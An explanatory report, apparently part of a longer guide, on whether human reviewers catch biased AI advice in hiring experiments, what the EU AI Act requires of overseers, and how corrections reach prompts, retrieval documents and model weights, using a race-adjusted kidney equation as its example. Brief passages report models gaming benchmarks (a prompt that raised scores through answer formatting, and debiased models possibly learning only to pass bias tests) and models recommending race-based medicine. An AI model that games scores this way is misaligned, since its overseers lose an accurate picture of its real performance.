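Without advice, the professionals tended to choose women over men, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. Fair advice reduced the tendency to favour women but not bias by nationality, and German professionals continued to disfavour Italian applicants. The fair AI gave no grades for gender or nationality, but the screen showed both, so the professionals could still use them.

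Professionals chose Italians less often when they received discriminatory advice. The effect on gender is less clear because the final report describes it in two ways. In the detailed analysis, discriminatory advice made choices more even between men and women overall, but led male professionals to favour men. The executive summary instead describes a bias against women. If the detailed analysis is right, choices became more even because the AI's preference for men partly offset the professionals' preference for women, not because of human oversight.

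Gaudeul and colleagues also tested the economist Khan's concern that even fair advice might help prejudiced people discriminate, and their experiment didn't support it. Professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much without AI as with it. Khan's concern would apply to an employer who hires a man unless a woman is at least two points better. Suppose the woman would score 7 in the job and the man 6. Without advice, the employer might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman, whereas accurate advice would show the one-point gap and lead the employer to hire the man.

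### Why knowing about the bias made little difference

Professionals who had been warned that their AI discriminated rated it no less fair than the others rated theirs. Many may not have objected to what the AI was doing. Before they saw any applicants, only 17% had called gender irrelevant to their choice, and only 10% nationality. Someone who thinks gender is reasonable to consider may see nothing wrong with an AI that considers it, even though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits such discrimination. It seems less likely that they didn't take in the warning, since the researchers had checked that they understood the task.

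Interviews with 13 of the professionals support this explanation and add another. Several thought fairness was for their employer to decide, and would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One banker asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most didn't know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination by AI.

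The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They thought they were better than AI at weighing an applicant's circumstances and judging qualities that come out in an interview. All 13 were volunteers, and the researchers didn't count how many held each view, so the interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. But if they are common, a button for overruling the system will achieve little until employers tell staff to use it against discrimination.

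An organisation can't tell from asking its staff how much they defer to a system. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed its recommendations.

### Hiring with race-biased advice

People followed biased advice far more closely in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed 1,526 simulated hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Of the four, two were white and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. All five were men, and the CVs indicated race through names and membership of student or cultural societies.

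The researchers simulated the AI recommendations. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates in a similar task, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked more white candidates than others.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
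|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Always favour other candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no advice or even-handed advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they favoured white candidates at nearly the same rate as the AI did. When it was severely biased, they went against it in only 9% to 15% of decisions.

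The 90% figure is less drastic than it sounds. Anyone who picks three of the four qualified candidates must include at least one from each group, so participants who followed the AI still interviewed somebody it had not recommended. Since the candidates were about equally good, participants may also have used the AI's advice to break a tie. Any one of those choices would be easy to defend, but breaking every tie in favour of the same group is unjust. Each participant saw at most two biased sets of recommendations, so they had little chance to spot a pattern.

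Careless participants don't explain the result, because the researchers excluded all 345 decisions (15% of the original 2,300) in which someone had picked the unqualified candidate. They also dropped 429 decisions because of an error in how often the simulated AI had recommended candidates.

### Interventions and awareness

Wilson and colleagues tried one possible remedy, an implicit association test, which is a sorting task that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test before choosing candidates made less stereotyped choices. For instance, their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs rose by about 13%.

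However, no single comparison between participants who took the test first and those who took it afterwards was statistically significant. The pattern also covers all decisions combined, including those made without AI advice. The test may have made people think more about stereotypes, but the pattern is weak evidence that it helped them resist a biased recommendation. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices.

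Some evidence suggests that people resist a bias better when they recognise it. Among participants who said the AI's advice had been unimportant to them, severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed choices by only 4% on average, compared with 49% for severe bias in the opposite direction. The familiar pattern may have been easier to spot. However, this analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the AI only after making their choices. Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on recommendations they had noticed were biased.

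The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. These participants were much less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI always favoured other candidates.

### Comparing the two experiments

A rough calculation shows how differently people responded in the two experiments. Suppose that for each choice, people either follow the advice or toss a coin. To match the advice 55% of the time, they would have to follow it in 10% of choices, because half of the remaining 90% would match by chance. To match it 90% of the time, they would have to follow it in 80% of choices.

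The American participants chose between near-equals under time pressure, so they had little else to base their choices on. The European professionals could see differences in education, income and interview scores, and they had just stated which characteristics they preferred. They also worked in hiring or banking, while most of the Americans had little or no experience of hiring. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered. In both, though, biased advice moved at least some choices in the direction of the bias, and people didn't selectively reject it.

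Neither experiment involved a dedicated reviewer who checks free text. Such a reviewer can delete a belittling sentence from a drafted letter and keep the rest, which is easier than rejecting a whole recommendation. But the bias may be harder to notice, because a letter has no grade or ranking to compare with other people's.

### Trained reviewers with time, authority and data

Supporters of human review can reply that both experiments tested it under poor conditions. Participants could not see how the recommendations treated each group across hundreds of cases, and some bias is visible only at that scale. The American participants had four minutes per decision. The European professionals had relevant experience but no feedback or guidance on when to overrule recommendations, and they were hiring people to add up numbers. A trained reviewer with figures for each group would be better able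 to notice bias. Clear rules would help her judge it, and with enough time and her employer's support she could act on it.

This argument is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. The finding that people rely less on advice they have noticed is biased supports it. The results from the law students who checked debt claims also support it, but less strongly. The students had training and caught most of their assistant's mistakes, but these were mistakes about legal requirements, and the assistant quoted the relevant passages.

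In the European experiment, warning professionals about a discriminatory AI made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that information alone is enough. But a general warning is much less specific than a table of results. The EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment didn't test this. A direct test would give such data to a random half of a group of trained reviewers, then compare how often each half overruled biased and fair recommendations.

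Even good data on groups don't show a reviewer which recommendations to overrule. Suppose a system recommends 50% of men for interview but only 40% of equally qualified women. Matching the men's rate would take ten more recommendations per 100 women, but the figures don't identify which women should get them. Overruling ten rejections at random would equalize the rates but treat individual women arbitrarily. The data would be more useful to someone with the authority to correct the system or stop using it.

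### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes many of those used in recruitment and in assessing creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people responsible for oversight must be in a position to:

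- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The European Commission's page about the experiment describes the law as proposed, and refers to overseers who can "fully understand" the system's output. The adopted article is less demanding and requires a proper understanding of what is relevant. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum share of biased recommendations that overseers must catch, so an organisation could meet the formal requirements without knowing whether its overseers ever correct one.

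The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its original timetable applied Article 14 to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Organisations can check the amended text of the Act to see whether the article already binds them.

### The dispute over oversight and fairness

Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *Better together*, identify three reasons people expect human oversight to make AI fairer. Overseers might correct bias and error, they can be held accountable where an AI system can't, and they can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. They argue that the AI Act recognises these aims but only partly puts them into practice. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, similarly criticises both the Act and the EU's data protection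 law, the GDPR, for requiring human involvement without adequately addressing its quality or how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

The two experiments are mainly evidence against the first reason. They provide much less evidence about the third, because the professionals in Italy and Germany saw only the information the AI had. They couldn't phone an applicant or ask about a career break, so the experiment didn't test whether people who know more about someone's circumstances would decide more fairly.

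Accountability is a reason to have a human overseer, however many errors the overseer catches, because an applicant who has been turned down may need someone to explain the decision and reconsider it. But holding overseers responsible won't necessarily make them more careful. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that decision-makers don't necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, perhaps because they see it as an authority. It would also be unfair to blame a recruiter for a pattern she had no way of seeing.

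Much of the disagreement is about what counts as oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight as effective only under certain conditions. According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, operators need enough information to evaluate a system's decisions and the authority to overrule it without fear of repercussions. Wilson and colleagues conclude that human involvement in its current form won't prevent biased hiring, but they would still keep people in the process. They recommend testing people and AI together and training the people who decide.

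Gaudeul and colleagues likewise recommend monitoring the final decisions and reviewing the cases in which people overrule the AI. An employer that tests only the AI may approve a system that treats Italian and German applicants alike and never find out that its recruiters are turning Italians down.

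## How corrections change prompts, retrieval documents and model weights

When a reviewer corrects an answer, the person who asked gets better advice, but the system will probably repeat the mistake unless somebody changes its prompt, its retrieval corpus or the model's weights. The prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. The retrieval corpus is the collection of documents that many systems search before they write an answer. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model writes, and they can be changed by further training, called tuning.

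### One correction and its reason

Suppose a doctor asks a clinic's assistant how to estimate a patient's kidney function. The patient is a Black man of 60 whose blood contains 1.4 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The assistant recommends an equation from 2009, which QxMD's *eGFR using CKD-EPI (2021 update)* gives as:

eGFR = 141 × min(SCr/κ, 1)^α × max(SCr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

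The reviewer replaces it with the 2021 equation. NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, from the US government's kidney research institute, gives this as:

eGFR = 142 × min(SCr/κ, 1)^α × max(SCr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Here eGFR is the estimated rate at which the kidneys filter blood, SCr is the creatinine level, and κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent α affects the result only when creatinine is below κ. The 2009 equation gives 63 for this patient but would give 54 for a white man with the same blood test. The 2021 equation gives 58 for both. The difference matters because a result that stays below 60 for three months is a standard criterion for chronic kidney disease.

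The mistake is realistic. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) found that several commercial models recommended race-adjusted kidney equations. Most reviewers in the study by Pfohl and colleagues let such answers pass.

The reviewer's edit doesn't show whether she objected to the race adjustment or simply preferred the newer equation. If she objected to the adjustment, the same correction applies to lung function formulas that adjust for race, but it may not if she only preferred the newer equation. The right replacement also depends on the region, since *Kidney function and kidney failure prediction in a large multiethnic population* (2026) notes that a European consortium has published a separate equation.

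The new equation is also imperfect, giving results that are on average about 4% too low for Black people and 4% too high for others, according to NIDDK. A version that also uses cystatin C, another substance in the blood, is more accurate and is particularly important when a result is close to a decision threshold, as this patient's is. A useful record of the correction would therefore give the reason, the source, the patients it covers and the date. Without these, whoever changes the system has to guess how widely to apply the correction.

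### Rules and examples in the prompt

The quickest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "For US adults, estimate kidney function with the 2021 equation and do not adjust for race." It takes effect with the next question. The organisation can also add a sample question with the corrected answer for the model to imitate.

Old examples then need checking. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that one wrong example among eight substantially degraded models' answers, and that they often adopted the rule behind the wrong example. An overlooked example that uses the 2009 equation could therefore undermine the new rule.

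A rule about which equation to recommend might also leave other answers unchanged. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients, and worked out how much the patient's race affected the estimates. GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for white patients with the same age, sex and creatinine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 22.7% higher, which is more than the 2009 equation would add, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's were only 0.8% higher. Newer models have replaced all three, but the same method can show whether a system still adjusts its estimates for race after it has stopped recommending the old equation.

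### An optimiser that reads written feedback

With hundreds of corrections, writing the rules by hand becomes slow. A prompt optimiser is a program that rewrites the prompt and tests the result. A widely used one is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built to learn from written feedback as well as scores. It divides the available questions into a feedback set and a selection set, and then works as follows:

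1. The model answers a small batch of questions from the feedback set, using the current prompt.
2. A scoring function gives each answer a score and a written explanation. Reviewers' comments can supply the explanation.
3. A second language model, or the same one, reads the prompt, the answers and the feedback, and rewrites the prompt.
4. The model answers the same batch with the new prompt. If the average score doesn't rise, GEPA discards the new prompt.
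5. If it does rise, GEPA scores the new prompt on the selection set. It then picks a prompt to develop further from those that lead on at least one question there.
6. When it has used up its budget of attempts, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

Step 5 keeps prompts even if they do well on only some of the questions. One prompt might be best for kidney questions and another for drug doses, and either could be a good starting point for the next revision. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, choosing prompts this way raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the prompt with the best overall score raised it by 6.1.

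Across all six tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3's average score on new questions from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights by rewarding good answers, raised it to 48.9. GEPA used about 3,900 attempts per task, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, and a variant of GEPA that combined parts of separately developed prompts lowered one instruction-following score from the original prompt's 36.9 to 28.2.

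*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) reports the test closest to expert review. Models had to detect whether a medical note contained an error, and GEPA's feedback included both the faulty sentence and its correction. With the new prompt, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, about the level of the better of two doctors (79.6% and 71.6%). The gain carried over to notes from a different source that GEPA had never used, where accuracy rose from 57.6% to 72.9%. The two smallest models did not improve. Annotators had inserted the errors, and other kinds of error may be harder for models to detect.

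A higher score can also come from better formatting. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8%, while rewriting the prompt by hand produced no significant gain. But the new prompt told the model to give only the final answer in the expected format, which turned some near-misses into matches. This helps with automatic marking but may not help a doctor who reads the answer.

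Someone still needs to read the optimised prompt before it goes live, and Myles and colleagues consider being able to read it an advantage for clinical use. Reading it may take a while because optimisation can lengthen the prompt. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), optimisation made a prompt four and a half times longer, with gains of 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points.

### How rules come to conflict

Reviewers correct one answer at a time, so nobody may notice that two of their rules contradict each other. The clinic's prompt might already contain the sentence "Take the patient's ethnicity into account where it affects treatment," perhaps added after an answer overlooked a genetic condition. The two rules would then conflict on kidney questions. The new rule would be better if it named the exception.

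*Insights Generator* (2026) describes a reasonable-sounding prompt change that made an AI agent worse at filling in spreadsheets. An automatic editor added an instruction to write a best estimate when unsure, on the grounds that an approximate value was better than a missing one. The agent's test score dropped from 0.80 to 0.58 because it began putting guesses in cells that were supposed to stay blank.

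Rules can also fail because there are too many of them. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a list of rules for replacing words in meaningless text. The model managed about 37 rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when the text contained as many replaceable words as possible. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) used a similar task and found that the same model's limit was 36 rules at only 50% accuracy, so these numbers depend heavily on the set-up. It also found that all seven models it tested followed rules less reliably the later they came in the list. This finding is more useful for reviewers, because people usually add new corrections at the end.

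### The New York prompt changes

Evidence from live services is more limited. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the New York study of drafted replies to patients, reports that use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% after refinements to the prompt, particularly among physicians. "Use" meant choosing to start from the draft instead of writing from scratch. The study covered more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

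The prompt changes may well have helped, because staff preferred short, informative drafts and a prompt can specify that style. But every clinician's system changed, so there was no comparison group, and some of the rise could come from staff getting used to the tool. The average for the whole period was close to 20%, so the 12% probably describes a fairly short time at the beginning. The figures also don't show whether the drafts became more accurate, because a clinician who starts from a draft may still rewrite most of it.

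### Finding the correction in the retrieval corpus

If the assistant got the 2009 equation from a document, it makes sense to correct the document. The organisation can edit or withdraw it, add an approved answer to the corpus, or change how the search ranks results.

Most systems first divide documents into passages, or chunks, often a few hundred words long. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the question. A common measure of similarity is:

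similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q and d are the lists for the question and the passage, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |q| and |d| are their lengths as vectors. The search passes only the few most similar passages to the model, so the quality of the answer depends closely on the quality of the search, as *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (2025) points out.

In this invented example, a doctor asks which equation to use for a Black patient, and the search passes on the top three passages.

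| Rank | Passage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old handbook: the 2009 equation, with its adjustment for Black patients | 0.84 |
| 2 | Leaflet on kidney disease in Black communities | 0.79 |
| 3 | New guideline: the 2021 equation | 0.77 |
| 4 | New guideline: instruction to stop using the 2009 equation | 0.74 |

The model receives both equations but not the instruction to stop using the old one. The passage with the old equation ranks first partly because it mentions Black patients, as the question does, while the new equation leaves race out. The guideline is correct and complete, but chunking has separated the new equation from the instruction. Putting them in the same passage would help, but withdrawing the handbook page would help more, because no question could then retrieve it.

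Adding an approved answer is quicker, but the search has to find it when someone words the question differently. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests this by storing corrections to reworded versions of the test questions and keeping the test questions out of the store. GPT-4 wrote the corrections, so the test doesn't show how well real experts' corrections would carry over to reworded questions.

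Changing the ranking also affects other subjects. If the search favoured recent documents, the 2021 guideline would rank above the handbook, but a recent newsletter could also rank above an older guideline that still applies.

A reported error may come from a gap in the corpus or from a failed search. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025) describes a company tool with a button for reporting incorrect answers. An expert gives the user the right answer and then checks whether the corpus contained it. If not, the company adds it. If it was already there, the case goes to the developers.

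### Expert corrections in a deployed chatbot

The best field data on adding corrections to retrieval documents come from CataractBot, which answered questions from cataract patients and their relatives at an eye hospital in Bangalore. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks of its use. The bot sent each answer immediately, marked as unverified, and a doctor or patient coordinator then confirmed or corrected it. A senior surgeon approved 205 of the checked answers for the retrieval corpus, editing about half of them, and rejected 85.

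Experts judged 65.6% of the bot's answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks, and 84.6% in the last four. The study had no comparison group, and the mix of questions or the experts' standards may have changed over the six months. The experts were also judging answers based partly on their own earlier corrections, which they would tend to accept. Still, the 19-point rise is large, and "I don't know" answers also became less common, as one would expect if the additions were filling gaps.

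Adding missing information is easier than replacing wrong information. About three quarters of the experts' corrections added something missing, and only 7.8% of the corrections to medical answers changed a fact. The kidney correction involves replacing wrong information, because the old equation stays in the corpus until someone removes it.

Conflicting corrections entered CataractBot's corpus. The bot's answer to one patient was to wait ten days after surgery before washing their hair, and one doctor approved it. Another doctor changed it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added that version to the corpus as well. The bot then gave the wait as "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days" on different occasions, and doctors kept correcting it to match their own preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest showing the person who approves an entry any existing entries on the same subject, and giving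 each doctor a separate part of the corpus. Separate parts would suit hair washing, where doctors reasonably differ, but not the kidney equation, where the clinic needs one answer.

Even an entry that everyone agreed on can become outdated. When a better kidney equation replaces the 2021 one, a clinic may update its guideline but forget the approved answers that staff copied from it. A link from each answer to its source would show which answers need another review. The organisation also has to decide whether to merge corrections into existing documents or store them separately, a choice *RAGOps* (2025) discusses. Separate storage, which *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) uses for user feedback, makes corrections easier to trace and remove, but also makes it easier to leave the original error in the document.

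### Supervised training and preferences

An organisation can tune a model on the corrected answers themselves. In supervised training, the software adjusts the weights to make each corrected answer more probable, by reducing:

loss = −Σ log p(next word | question, earlier words of the corrected answer)

If the model gives the right next word a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Real models work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same. The formula gives every word equal weight, so the number that corrects the equation counts no more than a polite phrase at the end.

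If the reviewer wrote only a comment, developers have to turn it into an answer before tuning the model on it. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a model rewrites its answer using written feedback, and developers then tune the model on selected rewrites. For a medical correction, the reviewer would need to check that the rewrite is correct.

The other common approach uses preferences. The original answer and the correction form a pair, with the correction marked as better. The usual way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r:

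P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The chance that a reviewer prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the reviewers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers can then use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, or apply the formula to the model directly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

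A preference doesn't record why the reviewer chose one answer over the other. If the corrected answer is also shorter and more formal, the model may learn to prefer short, formal answers. Pairs that differ only in the equation reduce this risk and separate the reviewer's medical objection from her taste in prose.

The amount of data each approach needs varies. Training on preferences generally takes more examples than training on rewritten answers, because a yes-or-no preference carries at most one bit of information, while a rewritten answer shows the model a whole response. Each preference takes less work to collect, though. One corrected answer is very little for either approach, since the model could memorise it without learning what to do for a woman of 45 with different blood results. For the kidney equation, the clinic could calculate correct answers for hundreds of invented patients,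 but most corrections don't involve a formula.

Tuning can also damage other abilities, since the model uses the same weights for every subject. A model might learn to avoid race altogether and stop mentioning real racial differences in rates of kidney disease. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data helps protect against this, but only testing will show whether it worked.

### The MedCalc-Bench audit

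An audit of MedCalc-Bench, a medical test set, gives a measured example of what better training labels can do. The set contains about 11,000 patient descriptions, each with a question asking for one of 55 medical scores. GPT-4 had extracted the facts used for the reference answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the answers with web search and a calculator, without seeing the original ones. They kept a new answer if at least four copies agreed, or if three did and another came close. At least 27% of the 1,047 original test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the description.

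Three physicians then worked through 50 cases in which the original and new answers disagreed strongly, with one physician per case. The physician's answer matched the new answer in 37 cases and the original in 10. These figures don't describe the whole test set, but they are good evidence that the new answers were better where the two disagreed strongly.

Ye and colleagues next trained two copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 4,593 cases, about 84 per medical score. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. Both started at 28% on the physicians' 50 cases. The copy trained on the original answers reached 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new answers reached 51.9%. The copy trained on the new answers was also about one point better on three related medical tests. Ye and colleagues didn't report tests of unrelated abilities.

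In the experiment, AI agents produced the training answers and physicians judged only the 50 test cases, so it did not test training on physicians' corrections. It shows that a model learns more from better answers, whoever supplies them, and that it can also learn errors.

### Comparing the routes

| | Prompt | Retrieval corpus | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, plus testing | Minutes to hours, plus testing | Usually days or longer |
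| Reach | Every question, including unrelated ones | Questions for which the search finds the entry | Potentially every answer, on any subject |
| Reversibility | Restore the earlier prompt | Restore or remove the document | Restore the earlier weights, which undoes the rest of that training too |
| Traceability | Version history shows the change, but not which rule shaped an answer | A log can show which passages the model received | Records can link data to a model version, but seldom one correction to one answer |

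The organisation also has to plan for changing models. Its documents will carry over, and its prompt may too. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini by nine points. Tuned weights stay with the old model, so the organisation would have to repeat the training on the new one, if the supplier allows it.

For the kidney correction, the clinic should withdraw the handbook page and add the new equation, with its warning, to the corpus. A prompt rule can correct the answers until then, and may need to stay if the model still uses the old equation from its training. Tuning is worth considering if reviewers keep finding race adjustments in many kinds of calculation, because prompt rules and documents would miss the formulas that nobody has thought of.

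### Regression tests

A fix for one answer can spoil others. *Trace2Skill* (2026), which adds instructions to an AI agent step by step, reports that one addition fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, while another fixed 26 and broke 46. The broken tasks were not ones that the additions had targeted. A regression test is a set of questions with known right answers that the organisation runs after every change. For the kidney correction, it might include these:

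| Question | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| The original question in several new wordings | Recommends the 2021 equation |
| Identical patients, one Black and one white | Gives the same kidney estimate |
| A lung function question about a Black patient | Doesn't adjust for race, if the recorded reason covers this |
| A question about how the 2009 equation worked | Still describes it correctly |
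| Questions about drug doses and appointments | Are as good as before |

The test questions have to stay separate from the data used for the fix, as they do when checking an LLM judge. GEPA's published scores come from questions that its optimiser did not use. *RuleChef* (2026), a system that writes rules for classifying text, keeps a new rule only if results on separate examples hold up. Without this check, its rules came to fit the failures it had been given and worked less well on other cases. The company with the report button added failed questions to its official test set, which is a good way to check that old errors stay fixed. But once the team has used those questions to design a repair, it needs new ones to test whether the repair works on other questions.

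The test also needs about 300 random questions to have a 95% chance of catching a change that breaks 1% of the answers, the same number as for a sample of unreviewed answers. To look for leftover race adjustment, the clinic could repeat the experiment by Han and colleagues on a smaller scale. With 200 simulated patients instead of 20,000, the margin of error would be about ten times as wide, or roughly 4.5 percentage points. That is narrow enough to detect GPT-4's 15% difference, but not Gemini's 0.8%.

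The test's answers also need correcting. If the clinic's test still listed 63 as the right result for the man in the example, the corrected system would be marked wrong for answering 58. Ye and colleagues estimate that the original MedCalc-Bench answers made leading models look 16 to 23 points less accurate than they were. A maintained version with corrected answers now exists, according to *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026).

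## How a feedback loop can preserve or strengthen bias

A regression test covers only the faults that somebody has thought of. If no reviewer objects to a biased answer, nobody corrects it or adds it to the test. A system can therefore keep much of its bias through many rounds of correction, and some ways of using corrections can strengthen it.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that a feedback loop removes only the bias its reviewers flag has three premises:

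1. Reviewers flag some kinds of biased answer much more often than others.
2. The organisation changes the system only in response to flags.
3. Each change removes answers like the flagged ones and leaves the rest as they were.

If all three are true, the remaining bias will increasingly be the kind that reviewers don't notice.

The first premise has good support. For instance, only two of the ten reviewers in the study by Pfohl and colleagues flagged the false claim about skin thickness. The second premise is true of many services, but not when an organisation runs its own audits. The third is the most doubtful, because a repair might also improve or worsen answers that nobody flagged.

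### Five rounds of review

Suppose that 5% of a system's answers are biased in an obvious way and another 5% in a subtle way. Reviewers catch 60% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones, and never flag a sound answer. After each round, the organisation changes the system so that the share they caught no longer occurs. The share of each kind that remains is:

remaining share = starting share × (1 − catch rate)^rounds

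| Rounds completed | Obvious bias | Subtle bias | True total | Rate that reviewers flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% | 5.00% | 10.00% | 3.25% |
| 1 | 2.00% | 4.75% | 6.75% | 1.44% |
| 2 | 0.80% | 4.51% | 5.31% | 0.71% |
| 3 | 0.32% | 4.29% | 4.61% | 0.41% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 4.07% | 4.20% | 0.28% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 3.87% | 3.92% | 0.22% |

The organisation sees only the last column, which falls by 93%, while true bias falls by 61%. The falls differ because the easily noticed biased answers disappear first, so the reviewers' catch rate across all biased answers drops from 32.5% to 5.7%. A manager who measured the catch rate at the start and assumed it stayed the same would estimate true bias at 0.7% instead of 3.9%. Halving the subtle bias would take 14 rounds.

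### When a repair affects unflagged answers

Some evidence suggests that reducing one kind of bias can also reduce others. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, taught models techniques that psychologists developed to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining somebody who doesn't fit the stereotype. When the training examples covered only gender, Llama 3.1 8B's bias on other subjects also fell by up to 14.8%. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that debiasing small models on gender and race also shifted their scores for nationality, religion and physical appearance.

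In the main tests by Raj and colleagues, however, training alone helped only modestly. The largest gains came from having the model check and revise its own answers for stereotypes. This check applies to every answer, not just the one a reviewer corrects. The researchers can't rule out that the models learned to score well on bias tests without changing how they handle social groups elsewhere.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, reported much less encouraging results. They made 160 attempts to debias ten fairly small models, each targeting one of gender, race, religion or profession, and then tested the models on all four. A score combining coherence with freedom from stereotypes improved significantly on the targeted subject in only 20.6% of attempts, and got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks on the other subjects. The score can fall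 because a model becomes less coherent, so a drop doesn't always mean more bias. Three of the four debiasing methods changed the model's internal workings directly, unlike training on reviewers' corrections.

The fourth method, an instruction in the prompt, reduced stereotyping on the targeted subject in 45% of attempts. Other prompt-based remedies have had similarly mixed results. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), asking a model to reconsider its answers reduced bias about nationality and physical appearance, made no difference for age or religion, and increased it for sexual orientation.

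These results may differ partly because the repairs taught different things. A general way of spotting stereotypes can apply to many subjects, while a fix for one stereotype may not. A reviewer's correction is probably more likely to generalise if it comes with a reason, such as "don't assume that older patients expect to be in pain".

The flagged rate can't show how the feedback loop affects overall bias. To see why, suppose we change the third premise in the worked example so that each round also affects the subtle bias that reviewers missed.

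| Effect of each round on missed subtle bias | True bias after five rounds | Real fall | Fall in flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 20% of it | 1.3% | 87% | 97% |
| None | 3.9% | 61% | 93% |
| Increases it by 10% | 6.3% | 37% | 89% |

The flagged rate falls by about nine tenths in every case, even when the subtle bias is growing.

### Less visible forms of the same bias

Training can also reduce the form of a bias that people readily notice while leaving another form in place. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that training older models with human feedback made the models' open statements about African Americans more positive but had no clear effect on their prejudice against African American dialect.

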